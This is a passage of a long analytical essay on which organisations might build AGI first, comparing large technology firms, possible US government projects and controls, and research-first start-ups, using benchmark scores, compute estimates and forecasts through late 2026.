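Google began using its own AI chips in 2015. Designing chips in-house saves money and lets the people planning the next Gemini tell the chip designers years ahead what calculations it will need. The other three firms also design chips, but none has yet used them to build a leading model of its own. Anthropic uses much of Amazon's Trainium capacity.

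Large technology firms get less of an advantage from their data than it seems, because competitors can get much of it too. Google owns YouTube and has copied the web for its search engine since the 1990s, Meta has the posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft owns GitHub, where programmers store their code. But The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train its models. The firms have promised not to use most of the data that competitors cannot reach, such as private email. Google, for example, says it does not train Gemini on people's Gmail messages.

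Firms whose products have a billion users can put a new model in front of a large audience as soon as it is ready. Google can put Gemini into Search and Android phones, and Meta can put its assistant into WhatsApp. But a large audience doesn't show that a model is good. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta's assistant had a billion monthly users. A month earlier, Meta had released the Llama 4 models, which disappointed developers so badly that Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's whole AI effort.

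Large firms can also keep funding a project through years of losses. Meta has lost more than $70 billion since 2020 on virtual reality headsets and related products, and it kept spending on them through 2022, when its shares lost almost two-thirds of their value. But this also means large firms can spend many years on the wrong project.

### What size costs

A large firm has more uses for each chip. Google can give a new data centre to Search, YouTube, DeepMind or cloud customers such as Anthropic, and the cloud customers have signed contracts. Anthropic only has to divide its chips between research and customers, and its research and commercial teams both want better models.

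Releasing a chatbot can also do more damage to a large firm. Google sells advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves fewer pages to show them on. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Two months later, Google's advertisement for Bard, its first chatbot, contained a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became news.

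This kind of caution slows decisions, and the delays lead some people to leave. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google called Meena, which the company described in a January 2020 paper. They pressed for its release, but Google kept it in-house, and in 2021 both men left to found Character.AI.

### Losing researchers and buying them back

Shazeer and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all present language models. All eight have left Google at some point. Several founded AI companies, including Cohere and Sakana AI, and one joined OpenAI.

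Large firms have since regained researchers by hiring a start-up's leaders and paying its investors for a licence or a minority stake. This avoids a formal takeover.

| Date | Buyer | Start-up | Leaders hired | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan | About $650 million |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas | About $2.7 billion |
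| June 2025 | Meta | Scale AI | Alexandr Wang | $14.3 billion, for 49% of the company |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen | About $2.4 billion |

Smaller labs lose people in the same way. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its staff for two years, Google DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 and Meta 64. DeepMind belongs to one of the largest companies and did almost as well as Anthropic, so size alone seems unlikely to explain departures.

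### Google from the transformer to Gemini 4

The transformer owed little to Google's computing power. Researchers there trained the larger version on eight Nvidia chips in three and a half days. Google contributed by employing the researchers and letting them publish the design, which others could then use. OpenAI released its first GPT model, based on the transformer, a year later.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had roughly 100 million users within about two months. The usual account, that Google had the technology but was too timid to sell it, is true only of early 2022. In April of that year, Google described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on nearly all the tests Google tried. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, and Google did not announce a model to match it, Gemini Ultra, until December 2023.

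A likely cause of those 16 months is that Google had two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, each building its own large language models and wanting chips. Google merged them in April 2023 under Demis Hassabis, and the merged laboratory built Gemini. Fear of harming Search is a less likely cause. It can explain why Google kept a chatbot from the public, but Google could still have trained a larger model in private.

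By late 2025 Google had caught up. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, found that Gemini 3 Pro led on five of the ten tests in its Intelligence Index that November. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led the whole index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

Google then went more than seven months without releasing a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash range. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows how far it fell behind. On the version of the index in use on 30 September, February's leader scored 30 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. The new Gemini 4 Argon also scored 53, a gain of 23 points in one release. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon took first place four weeks later, although only selected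 users could run it at first. Anthropic and OpenAI both passed it within three weeks.

Google fell 23 points behind and still raised its spending plans for the year. Its size did not prevent its two slumps, but it gave Google the money to recover from both.

### Meta's rebuilt laboratory

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 and for two years published the parameters of its best models. After Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, Zuckerberg bought the stake in Scale AI and, on 30 June, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs with Wang in charge. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some offers included signing bonuses of $100 million. A few recruits left within weeks. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and the next month Yann LeCun, who founded its original AI laboratory in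 2013, announced his departure.

Meta's spending produced results. *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62* (24/7 Wall St., 2 September 2026) reported that only two Claude models were ahead of Meta's latest, its fourth Muse Spark release in five months. Meta had recovered from an embarrassing failure to reach third place 14 months after announcing the new laboratory. In October it released two more models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept the parameters of both private. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives the Full version a score of 56, three points above GPT-6 Astra.

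That success looked less secure two weeks later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three of the index's tests and revised others. GPT-6 Astra rose to 57 on the new version. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Meta's Muse Wonder Full was also tested, so it must have scored 50 or less. It had gone from three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to at least seven behind, although neither model had changed.

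One possible reason is that Meta had prepared its models for the kinds of test in the old index. The new index is the first to rely mostly on private questions or answers, which makes it harder to train for. Alternatively, Muse may be weak at scientific research tasks, which the new tests include. In either case, the September result probably made Meta look closer to the frontier than it was.

### Microsoft and Amazon as investors and builders

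Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It hired Mustafa Suleyman in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products and build its own models, but its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI alone until October 2025. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100 chips, less than 1 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using by the end of that year. Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman in November 2025.

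Amazon began investing in Anthropic in September 2023 and released its own Nova models in December 2024. In February 2025, it announced a new version of its voice assistant Alexa that used both Claude and Nova.

Investing in an outside lab protects a large firm against backing the wrong researchers, but it also weakens the case for the firm's own laboratory. If users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant want a better model, Microsoft can get one from OpenAI or Anthropic immediately. Its own researchers would need time to produce a good model, and they have to ask for chips that cloud customers would already pay to use.

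The results so far are thin. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* compares that model with 26 others, from 16 developers in total, including much smaller companies such as Mistral and Thinking Machines. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the 16, although together they plan to spend $390 billion on capital projects this year. Much of that money goes to data centres for other companies' models, so only part of it could count as spending on a failed attempt to build frontier models. If OpenAI or Anthropic builds AGI, Microsoft and Amazon will have helped to pay for it.

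### Spending and scores

The current version of the Intelligence Index weights office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning at 25% each. The table lists the November 2026 scores alongside Epoch AI's median estimates of how much compute each developer was using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Model | Score, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
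| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| Meta | 996,000 | Muse Wonder | 44 |

The OpenAI score comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts OpenAI's model five points above GPT-6 Astra. The Muse Wonder figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta's stronger Full version would presumably score somewhat higher.

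Anthropic's four-point lead over Google is less impressive than it seems, because some of it may come from heavier use of inference. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the index and takes 44 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives $6.44 and about 21 minutes for Google's model, which also beats Fable 5.2 by a point on a separate index of coding agents. Letting a model work longer can raise its score a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for ten times the cost.

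Other measures also give a slightly different order at the top. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's own index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. OpenAI's model was better at mathematics and Anthropic's at software.

Meta's gap is too large to explain in these ways. Its laboratory had about five-sixths as much compute as Anthropic, yet Muse Wonder is 21 points behind and costs $6.95 per task, slightly more than Neon. Even with a score of 50, Muse Wonder Full would trail by 15. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 46 in October. The compute estimates are a year old and their ranges overlap, so they cannot show that Meta had as much compute as Anthropic in 2026, but they make it unlikely that a shortage of chips is the main reason for the gap.

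Large technology firms seem to need good organisation as well as talent to benefit from their size. If a good model were the only sign of a strong research group, any large firm that fell behind could be said to lack one. But there was separate evidence that Google's researchers were strong in 2022. They had invented the transformer, and DeepMind's AlphaFold had transformed the prediction of protein structures. Google also had the chips, yet it fell more than a year behind OpenAI. It recovered after it put its researchers and chips behind a single family of models.

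The word "only" is also too strong, because a large firm can spend money to improve a weak group. After Llama 4, Meta needed about 17 months and many billions of dollars to build a model near the frontier, and it has not taken the lead. If AGI arrives around 2030, as Metaculus forecasters expect, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each have time for another attempt. If AGI is a year away, they probably don't, and Google is the only one of the four whose size is likely to help it build AGI first.

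### Where SpaceX belongs

SpaceX, a large technology firm by its main sources of income, bought xAI in February 2026. xAI had developed as a start-up. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 and merged it with X, his social network, in March 2025. It had built its Memphis data centres and several generations of Grok models before SpaceX bought it, so Grok's record up to then is not evidence about what large firms can do.

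SpaceX also has an unusual mix of the advantages and disadvantages of size. It owns most of its chips and can build quickly. xAI had the first part of its Colossus data centre running after 122 days. X supplies it with fresh posts to train on. It has no advertising business on the scale of Google's or Meta's to pay for years of research, but it also has no search engine that a chatbot could harm. Its researchers have been leaving at a high rate, and half of xAI's 12 founders had left by the month of the merger.

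Grok's results are mixed. In August, Musk shared a post in which Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both scored 59 on an index of multi-step tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). In late October, Grok 4.7 did slightly better than Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work. But no SpaceX model was in the top six when the new Intelligence Index came out that month.

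SpaceX's income could soon make it even harder to classify. Anthropic probably supplied about a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and everyone else supplied about $9.5 billion. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay almost as much as everyone else combined, so SpaceX would earn about half its revenue by renting computers to a competitor unless its other businesses grew. It would still count as a large technology firm, but its main connection to frontier AI would be providing computers to Anthropic.

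## How governments could build AGI or take over its development

No government runs a laboratory that can match Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But a government can order a model off the market or take over the company that built it. The United States has the most scope to do this because most leading developers have their headquarters there.

A government could build AGI in its own laboratory, nationalise a company that is close to building it, or direct a joint project in which companies do the work. It could also let companies build AGI and control what they do with it through licences, contracts and export rules.

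In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US policy how likely a government-led project was to build an AI system that speeds up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build such a system first, by 2035. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that, on average, they gave a government-led project a 34 per cent chance of being the one to build it.

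| Form of government-led project | Chance |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories working together under government leadership | 14% |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| A company's project, nationalised partway through | 4% |
| One company, compelled by law | 3% |

Metaculus forecasters give a government project only an 11 per cent chance of building AGI first, compared with the workshop's 34 per cent. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. The workshop counted a project as government-led if the government both decided when to start and stop training and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit, even if a company did all the work. The two scenarios in which a government laboratory completes development add up to only 8 per cent. The workshop's estimate is also very uncertain, since participants' average 90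 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

The workshop's two conditions are a sensible way to distinguish a company under state direction from a state project. If officials received daily reports on a training run and could stop it, but the company finished the model and sold it as planned, that would be regulation. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not create a state project either, because officials would have had no say over the model's training. A government with both powers would have a state project, even if the researchers still worked for Anthropic.

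### The case that states will step in

The best-known forecast of a state project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the government might nationalise the labs outright, but he expected a less direct arrangement in which the leading labs would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

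Aschenbrenner argues that once officials believe AI will decide wars, they will not leave it to a start-up. In his view, a private company probably could not keep its models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. That help would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly and guarding the data centres. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of what would amount to the world's most powerful weapon.

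He expects the government to act late and then very quickly, as it did over Covid in March 2020. Work on the atomic bomb also started slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full programme began only in December 1941.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Two years later, no such programme exists. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI rather than to build AGI.

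Other parts of Aschenbrenner's forecast have held up better. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems, to change minds in Washington around 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came close to this when it found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government responded by controlling who could use the models, not by starting a project, though Aschenbrenner's deadline is still two years away.

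### What the Manhattan and Apollo programmes had that AI lacks

Cost would probably not stop a state project. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) scales the peak yearly costs of the two programmes to the same share of today's American economy. The last column of the table uses the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | AI in 2026 |
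|---|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly cost as a share of US output | 0.4% | 0.8% | A little over 2% |
| Equivalent today | $122 billion | $244 billion | $720–740 billion |
| Who had the expertise | Mostly university physicists | NASA and aerospace companies | AI companies |
| Who did most of the building | Companies under army contracts | Companies under NASA contracts | AI companies and their suppliers |
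| Main customer | The government | The government | Businesses and consumers |

A project that took the same share of the economy as Apollo did at its peak would cost about a third of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026, although some of their spending is for warehouses, ordinary cloud services and sites abroad. The project's annual budget would still be almost five times OpenAI's compute budget for that year.

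The larger difference is who employs the experts. In 1942 most of the physicists worked at universities, and no company was offering them large sums to build a bomb for itself. The government could recruit them with a wartime appeal and an academic salary. Today's AI researchers already work for companies that want to build AGI, and some have had offers worth $100 million.

Aschenbrenner mentions the wartime B-29 bomber programme, which is a closer parallel to AI than the Manhattan Project. The B-29 programme cost more, and Boeing developed the bomber in partnership with the military. But the government was Boeing's only customer for the B-29, so it had far more influence over Boeing than it has over Anthropic.

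People who want a national programme also disagree about which precedent to follow. An essay in Lawfare argues for the Apollo model because NASA worked openly and its inventions spread through the economy. A national programme would be harder to run openly if its purpose were to keep AGI from China. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies of any kind are misdirecting AI policy.

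### A new state laboratory

A government laboratory would require the least new legislation. The US Department of Energy already runs national laboratories with large computers and AI researchers, so Congress would mainly have to provide money. The amount would be large, since OpenAI's compute for 2026 alone costs about as much as the department's annual budget.

The US Department of Energy's own computers are much too small to build AGI. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is very roughly equivalent to 250,000 H100s, about a fifth of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of that year. The government could rent more computing power, or use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its orders ahead of other customers'. Using the act would speed up delivery but take chips from the American companies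 closest to AGI.

Hiring would be even harder. Under ordinary pay rules, few federal employees earn much more than $200,000 a year. The national laboratories can pay somewhat more because contractors run most of them, but they cannot match the equity that researchers get at Anthropic or OpenAI. Many of the best researchers are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get a US security clearance.

The Manhattan Project took 43 months from the decision in December 1941 to the first nuclear test. A state laboratory that started in February 2028, Metaculus's median date for the launch of a Manhattan-style project, would finish in September 2031 if it took as long. In late October 2026, Metaculus's median date for AGI was November 2030. To build AGI first, a state laboratory would therefore have to work faster than the Manhattan Project did, against companies that had been working on AGI for years.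 The 4 per cent chance that workshop participants gave this route seems about right.

### Nationalising a company

A government that took over a leading lab would start with the lab's models, methods and computing contracts, avoiding most of that delay. In the United States, this would almost certainly need an act of Congress. President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. The Constitution also requires fair compensation for property the government takes. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, enough to fund the Apollo program for six years at its peak annual spending.

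Some politicians have proposed a cheaper option, which is for the public to own shares in AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced on 2 June. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, which would go into a public fund with votes and board seats. Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to the Cato Institute, his administration already has stakes in about 20 companies. But Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public equity in AI companies.

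Owning half of a company's shares might not give the government control of it. At Anthropic, a trust and the founders hold most of the voting power, so Congress would also have to override those arrangements.

Nationalisation would be easier after a market crash. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argue for doing it then in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). The US government set a precedent in 2009, when it rescued General Motors in return for about 60 per cent of the company. The drawback for a government that wants to build AGI first is that it could buy only struggling labs cheaply, while Google would carry on, funded by its advertising income.

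The main practical objection to nationalising a lab is that its staff could leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard emphasises tacit knowledge, which researchers have gained from experience but never written down, such as which promising ideas fail in large training runs. Congress can transfer a lab's shares and computers to the state, but it cannot make people work there. If a third of Anthropic's researchers resigned, the government might own the best model at the time but have trouble building the next one.

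This objection will weaken if AI takes over more of the research. A government that seized a model able to do most of Anthropic's research would acquire much of the research team's ability. So nationalisation becomes more attractive as a lab gets closer to AGI, which is also when officials are most likely to be frightened enough to try it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

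### A joint project run by the state

Workshop participants thought a state was most likely to get AGI by directing companies that kept their own staff. Of the 34 percentage points they gave to state routes, 26 went to the consortium, the contractor and the compelled company. Under these arrangements, researchers could keep their pay and the government would not have to buy anyone out.

A merged project would also have more compute than any single lab. At the end of 2025, the five large American developers together had three and a half times as much as OpenAI alone. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, so the merger would immediately have given it only about 11 months' growth. Berg and Ho, using another method, similarly estimate that consolidation alone would bring larger training runs forward by about a year.

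Berg and Ho calculated that with Apollo-level funding as well, a national project begun in mid-2025 could have completed a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as much computation as was used to train GPT-4. The run would have required 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. The government could have supplied the power by giving the project priority for new gas plants. But 27 million is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Berg and Ho assumed full political support.

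A run of this size is also probably not what a project would need most. Kaplan put most of Anthropic's 2026 models at under 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer. A merger might help more by letting Anthropic's and OpenAI's researchers share methods that they now hide from each other.

Getting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to work together would take time. In April 2023, Google merged two laboratories it already owned, and it did not announce the first Gemini models until December. The three companies would also have to agree on a leader, a model design and how to divide the profits, and their shareholders could sue. Antitrust law would not necessarily prevent the companies from cooperating, because the Defense Production Act gives competitors some protection when they work together under a government-sponsored agreement.

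It is less clear whether the government could force a company to take part. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that whether the act applied depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the act's ambiguities helped both sides. A company could challenge an order to train a different model much more easily than an order for more of an existing product, which is the ordinary use of the law.

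Instead of carrying out the threat, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that discourages defence contractors from using its products. The dispute was about the second condition for a state project, because the government had access to Claude but could not use it entirely as it wished.

Contracts alone gave the Pentagon little influence. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in almost $200 million a day.

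### Control through licences, contracts and export rules

In 2026, the US government made the most progress with measures that left the companies in private hands. These measures cost little, require some expert testers but no large computers, and can take effect within a day.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most capable models. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which officials help choose. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

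Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much tougher approach and applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

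The immediate cause was apparently a report from Amazon that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for danger. There is no evidence that Amazon meant to hurt Anthropic, but its report helped take a competitor's best models off the market for more than two weeks.

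Under pressure from the administration but without an order, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing to see it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) noted in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Conner's description of it as a licensing system in practice seems fair, because companies are free to refuse but have seen what happened to Fable 5.

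The legal basis for compulsory permits is weak. According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block a permit system unless the administration could cite an existing law or Congress passed a new one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier models.

None of this amounts to a state project. The government delayed sales and gained early access to models for 30 days of testing, but it did not own the models or decide when Anthropic or OpenAI started or stopped training. The Cairo Review predicts that controls will tighten in stages. The government first demands information, then makes some releases conditional on its approval, and then brings the labs into classified work. A takeover would come only if those measures failed or a crisis broke out. By late 2026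 the United States had in practice reached the second stage and parts of the third.

These controls substitute for ownership as long as the government mainly wants to use good models and keep them from its enemies. It gets both without paying for research or recruiting staff. This is the strongest reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's forecast, because each new control removes one of the reasons for a government project.

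But the controls have an important gap for AGI, because the 30 days of access come before a release. A lab that kept its best model for its own researchers might have nothing to submit, and officials might not learn about AGI until it had been speeding up the company's research for months. The workshop participants similarly worried that a tenfold speed-up in research would attract too little attention for the government to act in time. Cotra's reading of METR's evidence implies that algorithmic progress at Anthropic is already two to three times as fast as before, and the government has not taken charge of any of Anthropic's training runs.

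A government that learned in time that companies were close to AGI could order them to halt training and enforce the order through its control of chip supplies and electricity. In the United States, this would let even a slow state project finish before the companies. But the order would not slow developers in China, so an administration worried about China would probably prefer to take over the leading American project rather than stop it.

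### When a project might start

Metaculus forecasters have pushed back the date when they expect a national AGI project to launch. The median forecast for *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020) was 27 June 2027 in July 2025. By late October 2026, it was 19 February 2028, based on 91 forecasters.

Even that date is probably too early. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters still had a quarter of their probability on dates before 10 July 2026, although the question was still open. A few may think that a project has already begun in secret, but most have probably not updated their answers. Removing that quarter would move the median from February 2028 to the point halfway, in probability, between that date and the upper quartile of July 2033. If the probability is spread evenly over those years, that point is around October 2030.

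That is about when the same forecasters expected AGI; their median date was November 2030. A project launched that late could be first only by taking over a company's nearly finished work.

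## Research-only start-ups, Chinese developers and open projects

Start-ups, Chinese developers and universities have fewer chips than the leading American labs. They also cannot make up for a late start by taking over a company that is close to building AGI, as a government could. To build AGI first, one of them would have to discover something the leading labs could not quickly copy, or catch up while something else held those labs back.

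### Start-ups with no product

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI has no product or revenue and that investors have valued it at $32 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in SSI, which SSI said would multiply its compute tenfold within a year.

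Press reports put that investment at about $5 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that SSI has $7 billion in total funding and more than 50 staff. But 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion in funding before Nvidia's deal, which would make the total about $12 billion.

Sutskever thinks the leading developers are relying on a method with diminishing returns. He divides recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). He thinks more data and compute still help, but that the next big advance needs new ideas. He sees the main flaw of present models as poor generalisation, meaning that they apply what they have learned to new situations far less well than people do.

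SSI can afford to test such ideas at full size. At $3 an hour for an H100, $5 billion rents about 69 million chip-days, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million. SSI could therefore pay for more than 20 runs as large as those used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It also does not have to share its chips with customers.

Nobody outside SSI can tell whether it has made the discovery it needs. In August one of its investors said a first model was imminent, and Globes reported speculation that the model could change its own parameters as it read. Present models only hold a new document in temporary memory and lose it when the conversation ends. SSI had apparently released nothing by early December. Nvidia got a rare look at the research before it invested, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), but Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use.

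SSI has many imitators. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) cites the venture firm Leonis Capital, which counted $94.3 billion invested in 119 research-first labs since 2024. Anthropic alone raised about twice that amount in 2026. Most of the 119 labs have no revenue.

One of the newest is Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, to speed up science with AI. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Startups* relays a Financial Times report that the company has raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people. Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has got further and released its first model in July 2026. None of its models was among the top six on Artificial Analysis' index in October.

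### Methods other than language models

Yann LeCun goes further than Sutskever. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he says that language models are useful and pass exams but will never reach real intelligence. After leaving Meta, he started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), a Paris company that builds world models, which are systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

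In LeCun's preferred design, one network turns a stretch of video into a short numerical summary, and a second network predicts the summary of what comes next. Training pushes the prediction towards the summary of the real footage. Because the system predicts summaries instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

LeCun often supports his argument with a calculation about children. Suppose the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second and a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. The child has then taken in

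2 × 10⁶ × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each processes about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need more than 100,000 years to read. The child has seen slightly more data in four years than the model gets from a large part of all public text. The comparison overstates how much information vision provides, because one moment of video is nearly identical to the next. Children born blind also grow up intelligent.

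LeCun has better evidence in robotics. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that robots have a success rate of only 12 per cent on real-world tasks. But AGI, as defined here, only has to do intellectual work, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical tasks.

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reported that it had about a dozen employees at its launch. It planned to do only research in its first year, and in September one of its vice-presidents still described it as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Papers by LeCun's circle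 support the training method mathematically but find current world models brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

For AMI to build AGI first, language models would have to stall short of it, and world models would have to start working before the leading developers switched to them. Neither condition looks close to being met. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster in 2026 than before, and AMI has no system to compare with them.

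Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, because they stop learning once training ends. If developers keep training a model, it tends to lose old skills as it gains new ones. Sutton thinks this forgetting can be cured, and he and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, is also pursuing learning from experience at his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. The company has named six more co-founders, some of them from DeepMind, according to *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026).

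### How long a discovery would stay secret

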